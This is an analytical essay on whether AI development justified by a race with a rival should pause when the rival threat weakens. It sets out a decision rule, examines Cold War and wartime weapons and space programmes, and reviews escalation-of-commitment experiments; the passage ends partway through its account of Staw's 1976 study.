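# Why AI development justified by a race rarely pauses when the rival threat weakens

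## What a race justification claims and when it should lapse

A race rationale is the argument that a risky project should go ahead because a rival would otherwise build the same thing first, with worse results. Governments have used it to defend weapons and space programmes, and AI companies and politicians now use it to defend rapid AI development. The argument weakens if the rival turns out to be absent, well behind, or willing to accept limits. That would be a reason to reconsider the project, but many of the people in charge continue. Whether they are wrong to do so depends on what the argument originally required and how much of that still holds.

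In the case of AI, the people in charge mostly work at frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Their main input is computing power, in the form of chips, data centres and electricity. A lab divides it among serving customers, capability research to train stronger models, and safety research to make models less likely to cause harm (Gan 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*). Since all three use the same chips, a lab can change its speed by moving chips between them, without shutting down.

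A slowdown is a reduced rate of progress, a pause is a temporary stop, and a cancellation is a permanent end. The labs call a deliberate slowdown "pacing". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it, and does not mean halting their training. Gan counts a pause as one way of pacing, so a promise to "pace" may or may not include a promise to stop anything. During a pause in Gan's model, capability research halts, but safety research continues and the stock of chips keeps growing, so the lab resumes with more computing power than it had before.

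### The premises

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so almost as quickly, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that this matters because the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI for censorship and repression, and stronger systems could free it from its dependence on human enforcers. A race justification like this needs five premises.

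1. A rival is trying to build the technology.
2. The rival could succeed first.
3. Its success would be worse than ours.
4. Our going faster prevents that success, or makes it less likely.
5. The danger we add by going faster is smaller than the danger we avert.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for a national race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They identify four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; sole control of it gives a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else; a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage; and some other actor is racing or likely to race. Many of their objections concern whether speed helps and what its downsides are, which none of these assumptions covers.

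Writers disagree even on whether the rival is racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability. Anthropic describes the Chinese Communist Party as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power and points to tens of billions of dollars of state money for AI and chips. Both can be right, since a country can want the strongest AI industry without racing to build superintelligence. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) recount in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* how an American think tank answered calls for a moratorium by pointing to the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. But a firm's ambition doesn't establish what its government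 intends, so anyone who uses a race to justify AI development has to say which rival they mean and what that rival is building.

Moving faster may also fail to keep the rival from winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models, so a lab that advances the frontier may also advance its rival. They add that a small lead might not give a country dominance. On their imaginary scale of capability, a country might need to reach level 30 while its competitor was still at level 15. If so, a rival's narrow win would do much less harm than the race justification implies.

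Rendall and colleagues count three dangers in a race between states. The other side may win. The race may start a war, because governments that fear a sudden shift in power are quick to strike in a crisis. And humans may lose control of the systems they are hurrying to build. People who use a race to justify development naturally focus on losing to the rival, but war and loss of control also count, and racing makes both more likely.

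### Four ways the threat can weaken

The rival threat is the chance that the named rival wins the race, and the harm expected if it does. The threat can weaken in four ways, and each undermines a different part of the argument.

A race justification fails if the rival never tried or has given up, because it depends on a rival trying. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, collects such cases, including the Manhattan Project, and concludes that nobody should advocate a sprint without high confidence that a rival is sprinting. If the race was the project's only justification, the absence of a rival effort is the clearest reason to cancel it.

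A rival that has fallen behind is still trying. The premise that it could succeed first weakens only gradually, and the gap can close again. Falling behind may also change how the rival behaves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that lagging participants were more likely to choose unsafe development. An idealised game is weak evidence about governments or companies, but if they do behave like the participants, a growing lead makes a rival victory less likely and also more dangerous if it happens.

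A rival that accepts limits may be as capable as ever, but the premise that it is trying to get there first lapses for as long as the limits hold and others can check them. If the limits depend on reciprocity, going faster also becomes counterproductive, because it would give the rival a reason to drop its restraint. A matching pause or slowdown suits this situation better than cancellation, because either side can reverse it if the other cheats.

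The rival may also have already won. It is then real, capable and perhaps as bad as everyone feared, but going faster can no longer prevent its victory, so the project needs a new justification, such as catching up. How far this applies to AI depends on whether the race has an end. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reserve the word "race" for a contest with a definite goal, which they take to be a decisive advantage. Anthropic considers the word misleading because it suggests a finish line, and instead describes an ongoing contest for advantage. Roussel and colleagues use a model that ends when one side succeeds, but concede that the loser might keep building. If no victory ends the contest, the race justification won't expire by itself, and somebody has to judge when the threat has become small enough for it to lapse.

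### A rule for continuing or stopping

A comparison of expected gains and losses shows how small is small enough. Continue if

pL + B > R

where p is the amount by which continuing reduces the chance of a rival victory, L is the loss from that victory, B is the value of the project's other benefits (net of what remains to be spent), and R is the expected harm from continuing. Solving for p gives the threshold:

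p* = (R − B) / L

The quantity p is how much continuing the project lowers the rival's chance of winning, which is easy to confuse with the chance itself. If the rival has a 60 percent chance when the project stops and a 50 percent chance when it continues, p is 0.1. It is zero when the rival has no chance of winning, and also when the rival is certain to win whatever anyone does.

Suppose that L is 100, R is 20 and B is 5, in any common unit. The threshold is 0.15.

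| p | B | pL + B | R | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 55 | 20 | Continue |
| 0.3 | 5 | 35 | 20 | Continue |
| 0.1 | 5 | 15 | 20 | Stop |
| 0.1 | 15 | 25 | 20 | Continue |

If p falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the threat has weakened a lot, but p is still above the threshold, so a project that continues may be following the rule exactly. If p falls further to 0.1, the project should stop, unless someone re-estimates the other benefits at 15, which lowers the threshold to 0.05 and justifies continuing. The harm from a rival victory, L, matters as much as its likelihood. If p stays at 0.3 but the rival adopts safeguards that cut L from 100 to 40, the threshold rises to 0.375 and the project should stop.

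Good and bad reasons for continuing are hardest to tell apart when B is re-estimated, because from outside the project continues in either case. Justified persistence means continuing because the remaining reasons, weighed afresh, still favour the project, whereas escalation of commitment means continuing to invest after evidence that the course of action is failing or no longer justified.

The rule helps somewhat in telling them apart. It leaves out money already spent, which no later decision can recover, although past spending can count indirectly because a half-built project costs less to finish. A higher estimate of B is credible if it rests on new evidence or was made before the threat shrank, but suspect if it appeared only when the old reason failed and is just high enough to make up the difference. B may also support a different kind of project. With p at 0.1 and B at 15, ordinary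 benefits make up more than half of the case, and a slower project might deliver most of them.

A sound decision to start a race does not by itself justify continuing it. In the discussion under the essay, Belfield accepted that the early decisions to sprint were defensible given what people knew, but found it striking that the build-up continued after accurate information arrived.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives three reasons against stopping or pausing AI development, which correspond roughly to pL, B and R: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. He writes of the safety reason that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but he attaches no such condition to the rival threat. If China stopped competing, the argument from benefits would still apply, and the passage doesn't make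 clear whether he thinks that argument is sufficient by itself.

### Slowing down

When a rival falls behind, slowing down is often the first sensible response. A project may have to exist to keep a rival from winning, but it may not have to run at full speed. In the earlier example with p at 0.3, the project should continue under the rule. Suppose a slowdown would cut R from 20 to 12 but cause a loss of 1 from delayed benefits. Slowing down is worthwhile as long as it raises the rival's chance of winning by less than 0.07. It might well raise the chance by more than that if the rival is close behind, but probably not if the project has a long lead.

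Gan models how much time a lab would lose by slowing down during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the baseline scenario, a lab at full speed crosses this period in 18 months. Halving the share of computing power devoted to capability research, from 50 to 25 percent, lengthens the crossing only to about 22 months, because the lab keeps acquiring chips. A developer with a six-month lead could accept this roughly four-month delay and still arrive first, provided the rival did not speed up. Gan offers these numbers as an illustration, not as estimates for any real lab.

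Some who use the race rationale accept this logic. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues for denying chips to autocracies because the delay would give democracies a "buffer" to "spend" on building AI more carefully. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months and warns that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures. Anyone who defends a lead because it allows more caution is predicting that they will slow down as the lead grows.

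In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that the United States should first pause AI research and try hard for an international deal. It should resume, "as slowly as possible without losing to China", only if that effort failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. Lifland also thinks that the United States could not make the risk very small just by using up its lead, because doing so would take many years of delay and the lead is far shorter than that.

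Roussel and colleagues express the effect of a lead as a formula. In their game two states each choose to race, with a 15 percent chance that the winner loses control of its system, or to pause, which removes that chance but makes winning less likely against a rival that races. If the rival pauses, the front-runner does best to pause too when

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × [1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)] × P(lose) − 1

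C is the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against a safe win worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, s is the level of safety while racing (0.85), σ is the uncertainty about the technology, and P(lose) is the front-runner's chance of losing if both pause. In a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the threshold at parity is about 1.6, meaning a pause makes sense only if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the front-runner's lead gives it an 88 percent chance of winning, the threshold falls below zero, so it should pause however small the harm from catastrophe. Even if the rival keeps racing, the same lead lowers the front-runner's threshold from about 8.9 to 1.4.

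The lead has the opposite effect on the laggard, raising its threshold for joining a pause from 1.6 to about 3.6. There is a range in which the leader rationally holds back while the laggard sprints. The model has only two players and one move, and a state that pauses can still win, so its "pause" is closer to what most people would call a slowdown. The model still suggests that a leader who slows down should keep watching the rival.

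### An incentive to race is not a reason to race

Racing may be unwise even for the racers, although everyone is racing and has an incentive to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to assume. If both sides hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up with less than if they had both held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. To account for catastrophic risks, they lower the payoff from mutual racing to 1. This makes mutual racing a worse outcome but does not by itself change the choice, since 1 is still more than 0. They also argue that each side can influence the other's choice. Racing makes the other side more likely to race, while cooperation and deterrence can make it less likely to.

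*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the situation is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that each side prefers to hold back if the other does. The payoffs above would fit that description if racing alone were worth 2 instead of 4, because an uncontrolled system would ruin its builder as well. Credible news that a rival has accepted limits removes the reason to race in a trust dilemma, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone is worth 4 and holding back is worth 3.

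Katzke and Futerman also argue that the assumptions that make a race attractive make it extremely dangerous. This means L and R tend to rise together. If superintelligence doubled both L, the loss from a rival's victory, and R, the expected harm from building it, the threshold in the earlier example would rise slightly, from 0.15 to 0.175, so higher stakes do not automatically strengthen the case for racing.

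A lab's incentives can also diverge from the rule because the lab bears only part of the danger it creates. In Gan's model, each of three labs counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. If we use a third of R in the example and keep L and B the same, the threshold falls from 0.15 to about 0.017. When p is between those two figures, the lab still gains by going on, although the race rationale has lapsed for everyone else. Gan also finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. That gives a lab a fair reason to ask for a rule that binds all of them, but the expected harm of going on still exceeds the expected benefit.

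## Weapons and space programmes after the rival threat changed

Between 1944 and 1991, American leaders learned several times that a rival they had raced against was absent, behind, beaten or ready to accept limits. In three famous cases they carried on with the programme. These were the atomic bomb project, the missile build-up of the early 1960s, and the multiple-warhead missiles that followed. In three other cases they cut the programme. Declassified papers show fairly closely what officials knew and when, at least for the atomic bomb and the early missile build-up, so these cases allow a first test of the claim that projects justified by a race rarely pause.

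### The atomic bomb after Strasbourg

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, was urgent because of fear of a German bomb, but that fear was never the only reason for the project. *"Always" the target?* (Makhijani, 1995) quotes a March 1942 memo in which Vannevar Bush, President Roosevelt's chief science adviser, warned that it would be "exceedingly serious" if the enemy succeeded first, but also predicted that an American bomb might decide the war.

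The army sent the Alsos mission, a small unit of soldiers and scientists, into Europe behind the advancing troops to find out how far the Germans had got towards a bomb. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, describes the unit's breakthrough in Strasbourg. The unit entered the city on 25 November 1944 and a day later found several German physicists posing as hospital staff. The physicists revealed little, but their letters and papers showed that as late as August 1944 Germany had no useful amount of uranium-235, the form of uranium it would have needed for a bomb, and had only recently begun work on a reactor.

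Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, judged that the Germans were about where the Americans had been in 1940. Bush accepted this and told General Eisenhower's chief of staff that the army could take another two years to win the war, if it had to, without facing a German bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was more guarded, writing in March 1945 that the evidence tended to confirm that the Germans were behind. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Goudsmit's later observation that the Strasbourg papers were found eight months before the first American test.

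Those eight months were long enough to reconsider, but work on the bomb continued at full speed. Major Robert Furman, who managed atomic intelligence day to day, had expected to close the Alsos mission once it found no German progress. Instead, the government gave it more staff and equipment and used it to keep German uranium, laboratories and scientists out of Soviet hands.

Officials now meant to use the bomb against Japan, which had never been a rival in the race to build it. According to Houghton, American intelligence dismissed Japan as an atomic threat because it lacked raw materials, industrial capacity and enough qualified physicists. Makhijani shows that officials had considered using the bomb against Japan well before Strasbourg. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet, partly because the Japanese would learn less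 than the Germans from one that failed to explode. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use it against Japan. Groves told the secretary of war in April 1945 that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan".

Makhijani admits that the early evidence is fragmentary, and the 1943 discussion took place when nobody could know what the war would look like once a bomb was ready. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon. On either account, the second reason existed before the news that removed the first. It is therefore more credible than a reason invented to justify continuing, and the decision to continue looks more justified than the sequence of events alone suggests.

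Some of the other motives for continuing the Manhattan Project were unrelated to the war. Congress had begun to ask what the project was for, and Truman, then a senator, had tried to investigate it. Jack Madigan, a War Department official, remarked that Congress would not investigate the project if it succeeded and would investigate nothing else if it failed. James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism". Madigan and Byrnes had an interest in showing that the spending was justified, which is close to what psychologists call self-justification.

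### The scientist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the project's bomb laboratory, resigned at the end of 1944. Holdren's *Retrospective* calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail to build a bomb. In *Rotblat Account* (1985), he says that he had joined to prevent a Nazi victory. In March 1944 he was shocked to hear Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then allies. When he learned that Germany had abandoned its project, he writes, "the whole purpose" of his being there was gone.

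Rotblat later asked colleagues why they had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the theory would work, and these scientists planned to debate the bomb's use after the test. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all of these people were a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let others decide. He was recalling conversations from decades before and gives no numbers. Of these reasons, only the one about Japan is a benefit that a government should weigh, because satisfying curiosity and protecting a career benefit the scientist.

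Ignorance may also explain some of it. A reader of Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* argued that Rotblat acted on information available to everyone at Los Alamos. Anyone there could certainly have drawn one of his inferences, that if the Americans, with all their resources, were taking so long, the Germans were unlikely to be first. But an article in The New York Review of Books suggests that Rotblat got the Alsos news from James Chadwick, the senior British scientist, who had presumably heard it from Groves. Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theoretical division, told Makhijani that he had believed Germany was the first target until it surrendered.

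Security officers produced a file that accused Rotblat of spying. He showed that much of it was invented, but they still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. He told people he was worried about his wife in Poland and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

### The missile build-up after the "missile gap"

In the late 1950s American leaders feared a "missile gap", meaning a Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) large enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The forecasts behind this fear differed between agencies. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the agency in 1960 expected the Soviets to have 150 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, while the Air Force expected 200 and the Army and Navy 50.

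These figures came down in stages. In April 1960 an intelligence working group could find only one operational Soviet ICBM site. In June 1961 the official estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers, which officials soon called "probably too high" in a briefing the State Department has since published. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) closed the gap on 21 September by lowering the estimate to 10 to 25 launchers. Belfield dates the reversal to June and puts the number at four, following the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation. The documents support neither detail, but they support Belfield's main point, since the United States already had 42 ICBMs and 80 submarine-launched Polaris missiles.

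The Soviet Union was still a threat. The same estimate confirmed 250 to 300 medium-range launchers, most within range of Europe, and forecast 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, expecting about 250 ICBM launchers by then.

Two days later Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, proposed in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* to raise the number of ICBMs and Polaris missiles from 122 in 1961 to 1,887 in 1967. He described the Soviet build-up as "deliberately paced, not a crash program" and did not argue that the Soviets were ahead. He wrote that the United States needed the missiles so that after a Soviet attack it could strike bomber bases and missile sites while holding enough in reserve to destroy Soviet cities.

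The new intelligence had some effect on missile orders. The Air Force and Navy wanted 3,569 missiles by 1967, almost twice McNamara's figure. For the 1963 budget, the Air Force asked for 600 more Minutemen, the main American ICBM, and McNamara offered 100. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, protested in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* (1961) that such reductions were "not justified". Taylor reported in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* that missile production would slow, and that yearly funding for long-range nuclear forces would fall from $9.3 billion in 1962 to $4.1 billion in 1967. Belfield writes in the discussion under his essay that the United States "didn't slow down on ICBMs in 1960-2", which is true of missiles entering service but not of new orders.

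Still, most of the advisers who reviewed McNamara's plan thought it was larger than military needs justified, especially given the new intelligence. They wondered whether the 29 Polaris submarines already on order would be enough, instead of 41. They also expected even a slower build-up to be hard to sell to a public that had learned to equate security with more missiles.

By 1963 the justification had changed twice. An internal critique from that year, also in the State Department collection, compares the Pentagon's successive arguments with its numbers.

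| Year of plan | Main justification | Planned US missiles | High-urgency Soviet targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961, for 1967 | Destroying Soviet forces | 1,987 | 1,225 |
| 1962, for 1968 | Limiting damage to the United States | 2,163 | 848 |
| 1963, for 1969 | Assured destruction of Soviet society | 1,972 | 750 |

The number of high-urgency targets fell by nearly 40 percent, but the missile total hardly changed. The critic suspected that McNamara had settled on the fewest missiles the armed services would accept, then found arguments to justify that number. Cutting the planned Minuteman force from 1,200 to 950 would have saved about $1 billion over five years. The case for the extra 250 depended on six pessimistic assumptions all being true. Even if each had a 50 percent chance, the probability of all six was 1 in 64. But the cut would save only $50 million in the next budget, and it would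 give supporters of Barry Goldwater, the hawkish Republican senator, something to attack. The critic let the matter drop, predicting that the Pentagon would "change the rationale of the DOD figures without changing the figures".

The build-up did end, and the Minuteman force stopped at 1,000 missiles. In December 1963, Gordon told the new president in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* that the forces were nearing a level where more missiles would "serve no useful purpose", and that Congress and the public might now accept a slower pace. By the State Department's published estimate, the Soviet Union had 105 to 120 operational ICBM launchers in October 1963, which was within the range analysts had forecast two years before. The slowdown after the missile gap came late, and the reasons for the remaining missiles kept changing.

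### Multiple warheads after the missile-defence treaty

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. Missile defence was a leading argument for building MIRVs, because a defender facing several warheads per missile needs many more interceptors. McNamara's 1961 draft already mentioned multiple warheads and decoys as ways to get through Soviet defences. In the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22* (1963), American analysts thought that missile defence might become the largest new Soviet military programme. By 1966 the Pentagon was presenting MIRV as a hedge against a full-scale Soviet defence and against Soviet MIRVs. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, which covered plans for the 1968 budget, recommended 31 submarines with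 MIRVed Poseidon missiles and 400 MIRVed Minuteman IIIs.

The Soviets never built the full-scale defence and protected only Moscow. In May 1972 the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors each. By then the United States had been deploying MIRVs for two years. It continued, converting all 31 submarines and fielding 550 Minuteman IIIs.

Officials had other reasons for MIRV. The Soviets might break the treaty or withdraw from it, which either side could do with six months' notice. A companion agreement froze missile launchers at levels that gave the Soviets more of them, and extra warheads offset that advantage. The armed services also wanted to cover more targets, which had been part of MIRV's appeal from the beginning. The Soviets also had not accepted limits on MIRV itself. In 1970 the Americans proposed a ban that depended on inspections inside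 the Soviet Union, the Soviets proposed one that left them free to run tests, and each side rejected the other's proposal.

The need to hedge against cheating could justify finishing the technology and keeping a production line open, but it was a weaker argument for deploying the whole planned force when the treaty had just capped the defences that force was meant to overcome. The Soviets began deploying their own MIRVs on larger missiles in the mid-1970s, and American strategists then worried that these could destroy Minuteman missiles in their silos. Henry Kissinger, who had been national security adviser during the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs.

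### Programmes that presidents cut

The United States began work on biological weapons during the Second World War, fearing that Germany and Japan were doing the same, and later continued it to counter the Soviet Union. In 1969 Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, pressed for a review, which the National Security Council ran over several months. On 25 November President Nixon renounced biological weapons and restricted research to defence. He said their effects were unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable. His advisers added that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack, and that an American programme could show poorer countries how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years.

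Nixon did not act on news that the Soviets had stopped or fallen behind. They kept their programme, signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons effort in history. Belfield notes that Soviet leaders assumed the Americans would cheat as well. This case shows that a president can end a weapons programme while the rival continues, if he thinks the weapon adds little to the existing arsenal.

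The Apollo programme is a better example of a race rationale lapsing. Kennedy proposed the Moon landing in 1961 to beat the Soviet Union at something spectacular, and Apollo 11 did that in July 1969. NASA had planned ten landing missions. It cancelled Apollo 20 in January 1970, mainly to free the rocket for the Skylab space station, and two more missions in September after Congress cut NASA's budget. By then it had already bought most of the hardware. The last landing was Apollo 17, in December 1972.

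Although the last three planned Moon landings were cancelled, NASA kept flying the remaining missions for more than three years after winning the race, mainly for science. In January 1972 Nixon approved the space shuttle, so the agency's human spaceflight programme continued with a new vehicle and a new purpose.

The fastest cuts came in 1991. After hardliners failed to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August, officials in Washington worried less about a Soviet attack than about who would control Soviet nuclear weapons if the country broke up. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy them, and would remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He also cancelled several programmes still in development, including mobile versions of two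 ICBMs. He asked Gorbachev to respond in kind, which Gorbachev did eight days later. Because these Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were parallel promises with no means of verification, they took weeks, whereas the last arms treaty had taken nine years.

### Why some programmes stopped

The two groups differ in several ways at once.

| Programme | Stage when the threat changed or the cut came | Other uses | Main cost of stopping | Result |
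|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Eight months from a test | War with Japan, power over the Soviets | Blame for wasted money | Continued |
| Missile build-up | Hundreds on order | Deterrence, striking Soviet forces | Conflict with the services, charges of weakness | Continued more slowly |
| MIRV | Two years into deployment | More targets, offsetting Soviet launchers | Giving up an advantage without a Soviet ban | Continued |
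| Biological weapons | Already in stock | Few that nuclear weapons did not cover | Small | Ended |
| Last Apollo landings | Main goal reached | Science | Loss of hardware already bought | Ended |
| Short-range nuclear weapons | Deployed for decades | Few after the Warsaw Pact dissolved | Small | Mostly withdrawn |

A president could have stopped any of the six programmes, so formal authority explains little of the difference between them. The number of people who could make stopping politically difficult varied more. Nixon and Bush acted largely by order, on weapons that few in the armed services would defend. On Apollo, Congress also wanted cuts. But McNamara was bargaining with services that wanted nearly twice as many missiles as he did.

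It also mattered that from 1943 Groves controlled all American atomic intelligence as well as the bomb project. He was the person best placed to learn that the German threat had gone, but his project depended on that threat, and nothing obliged him to tell anyone who might have ordered a review. Congress has since required reviews of weapons programmes that run far over cost, known as Nunn–McCurdy reviews, but a rival's collapse does not trigger one.

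Projects close to completion survived, while presidents cut those that had already served their purpose or were in storage. That fits experiments in which people become keener to finish a task as they get closer to the end. Apollo is a partial exception, because NASA cancelled landings for which it already had much of the hardware. But Apollo 11 had already met the original goal, so the task was no longer unfinished in the same sense.

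The clearest difference between the programmes that continued and those that stopped is whether they had another use. Those who continued the bomb, the missiles and MIRV could each name a second purpose that mattered to them, and had usually named it before the first no longer applied. Nobody had much further use for anthrax bombs or nuclear artillery shells in Europe. In the earlier rule, this means the other benefits, B, were still large for the first group and had become small for the second. If that is right, some of what looks like inertia was a judgment about B, though not necessarily an honest one. The 1963 critique suggests that nobody made that judgment honestly for the missiles, at least not for the last few hundred.

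Six cases are too few to separate the effects of these factors, since most of the factors point the same way in each case. Comparing the American and Soviet biological programmes helps a little more, because the weapon was the same and both countries signed the same treaty. In the replies to his essay, Belfield attributes the Soviet expansion to a large military and industrial complex with a stake in the programme, which shaped how leaders saw sunk costs and the need for the weapon. The American programme had no such lobby. This difference supports the idea that constituencies matter, although Soviet fear that the Americans were cheating could also have caused the expansion.

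### Were the first two races real?

Belfield mainly argues that the atomic and missile races were illusions from the start, or nearly so. In June 1942 Germany decided against a full bomb programme because it would take too long to affect the war and needed scarce materials and labour. Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, also could not rule out that a bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. The Soviets, on Belfield's account, decided in 1958 not to build up their ICBMs. The American sprints therefore countered nothing and only brought dangerous weapons forward, by perhaps a decade for the bomb and five years for large ICBM forces.

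Belfield's argument is solid for Germany but needs qualifying for the Soviet Union. In September 1961, American analysts concluded that the Soviets had passed over their first missile because it was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, and were working urgently on a better one. The analysts still expected the Soviets to want several hundred launchers. By 1963 they saw no sign that the Soviets were trying to match American numbers, which supports Belfield's argument, but a rival who skips one generation of a weapon may have postponed the contest rather than given it up. The estimates of how far each sprint advanced the weapons are also speculative, because they assume that the United States would have moved much more slowly without the mistaken fear.

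One reader accused Belfield of hindsight, arguing that nobody in 1941 could rule out a German bomb and that a Nazi monopoly would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of it justified the project. Belfield largely agrees about starting the project, and his case is stronger against continuing it. But American intelligence, having overestimated the German threat, went on to underestimate the Soviet one. Houghton shows that after the war it put the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb at 1953, and the Soviets tested one in 1949. Anyone who had called for a halt in 1945 because no rival was close would have been relying on the same kind of forecast. However, the Soviets succeeded so quickly partly by spying on the Manhattan Project, so the American project had helped create the rival that later justified more weapons.

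Another reader objected to Belfield's method, pointing out that both of his main cases support his view and that he mentions only in passing the times when a country underestimated its enemy. Two examples are not enough to show that people generally imagine races. Belfield conceded the point. He said he had not defined the set of cases he was drawing from, might have "selected on the dependent variable" (chosen cases because they had the outcome of interest), and had relied mainly on two books. He replied that he had meant the essay as a cautionary tale, to make people ask whether they were in such a situation. The essay works well for that purpose, but it is not evidence of how often the situation arises.

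### The missing cases

The same problem affects the claim that race-driven projects rarely pause. Historians are more likely to write about projects that continued, because these leave behind bombs or missiles and participants' memoirs, while a project stopped early may leave only a file in an archive. Suppose that 100 projects lose their race rationale and half of them stop. If historians write about 40 of the 50 that continued and 10 of the 50 that stopped, 80 percent of the projects in the literature will be ones that continued.

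Forgotten cancellations are easy to find. A commenter on Belfield's essay mentioned the nuclear-powered aircraft, which its champion in Congress defended by arguing that the Soviets were ahead. Kennedy ended it in March 1961 after nearly 15 years and about $1 billion. McNamara's list of September 1961 included a rail-based Minuteman and Skybolt, a ballistic missile for bombers. The administration cancelled the rail-based Minuteman within three months and Skybolt in December 1962. Poor technical prospects and cost did more to kill these projects than any news about the Soviets, so they are not clean counterexamples, but they show that a race rationale did not protect a project from cancellation.

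The tally also depends on how one divides and classifies the programmes. The missile build-up continued if it is treated as a single case, but several of its weapons were stopped and could be counted separately. The build-up could equally count as a slowdown, and Apollo as a cancellation or as a change of vehicle. The even split between the six programmes here does not indicate how often programmes stop, because they were chosen to show both outcomes.

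To measure how often projects justified by a race pause after the threat weakens, researchers would need a list of all such projects, including those that never got far. No such list exists. They would also have to establish when each threat weakened and when the people in charge knew it, and decide in advance what counts as a pause. Secrecy would bias the results, because governments release papers on old and famous programmes first, and American archives are far more open than Soviet ones. For now, the evidence shows that several major projects outlived the threat that had justified them and others did not, which is not enough to conclude that such projects rarely pause.

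## Experiments on why people persist with failing projects

When the Alsos mission reached Strasbourg, the atomic bomb was eight months from a test, the project had cost a great deal, and officials would have to answer for the money. Any of these facts could explain why work continued, but nobody can rerun 1944 without one of them. In a laboratory, an experimenter can give two groups the same project and change a single detail. Psychologists have done this since the 1970s, mostly with invented business decisions. Because they study escalation of commitment, their projects are nearly always failing, whereas a project in a race may be going well when its justification disappears. Only some of the causes they have identified depend on the project failing.

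### Responsibility for a bad decision

In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a company with two large divisions. The company first had $10 million for research and development, all of which would go to one division. Half the students chose the division themselves, while the other half read that a predecessor had chosen it. Staw then told half of each group that the chosen division had since done well, and the other half that it had done badly. Finally, all the students divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

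Students who had chosen a division and then seen it do badly gave it about $13 million on average, while the other three groups averaged between about $8 million and $9.5 million. Even if a struggling division deserves more research money, that cannot explain the whole difference, because students who had inherited the same bad results gave it much less. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, in which people defend an earlier choice by acting as if it had been right, usually by investing more in it.

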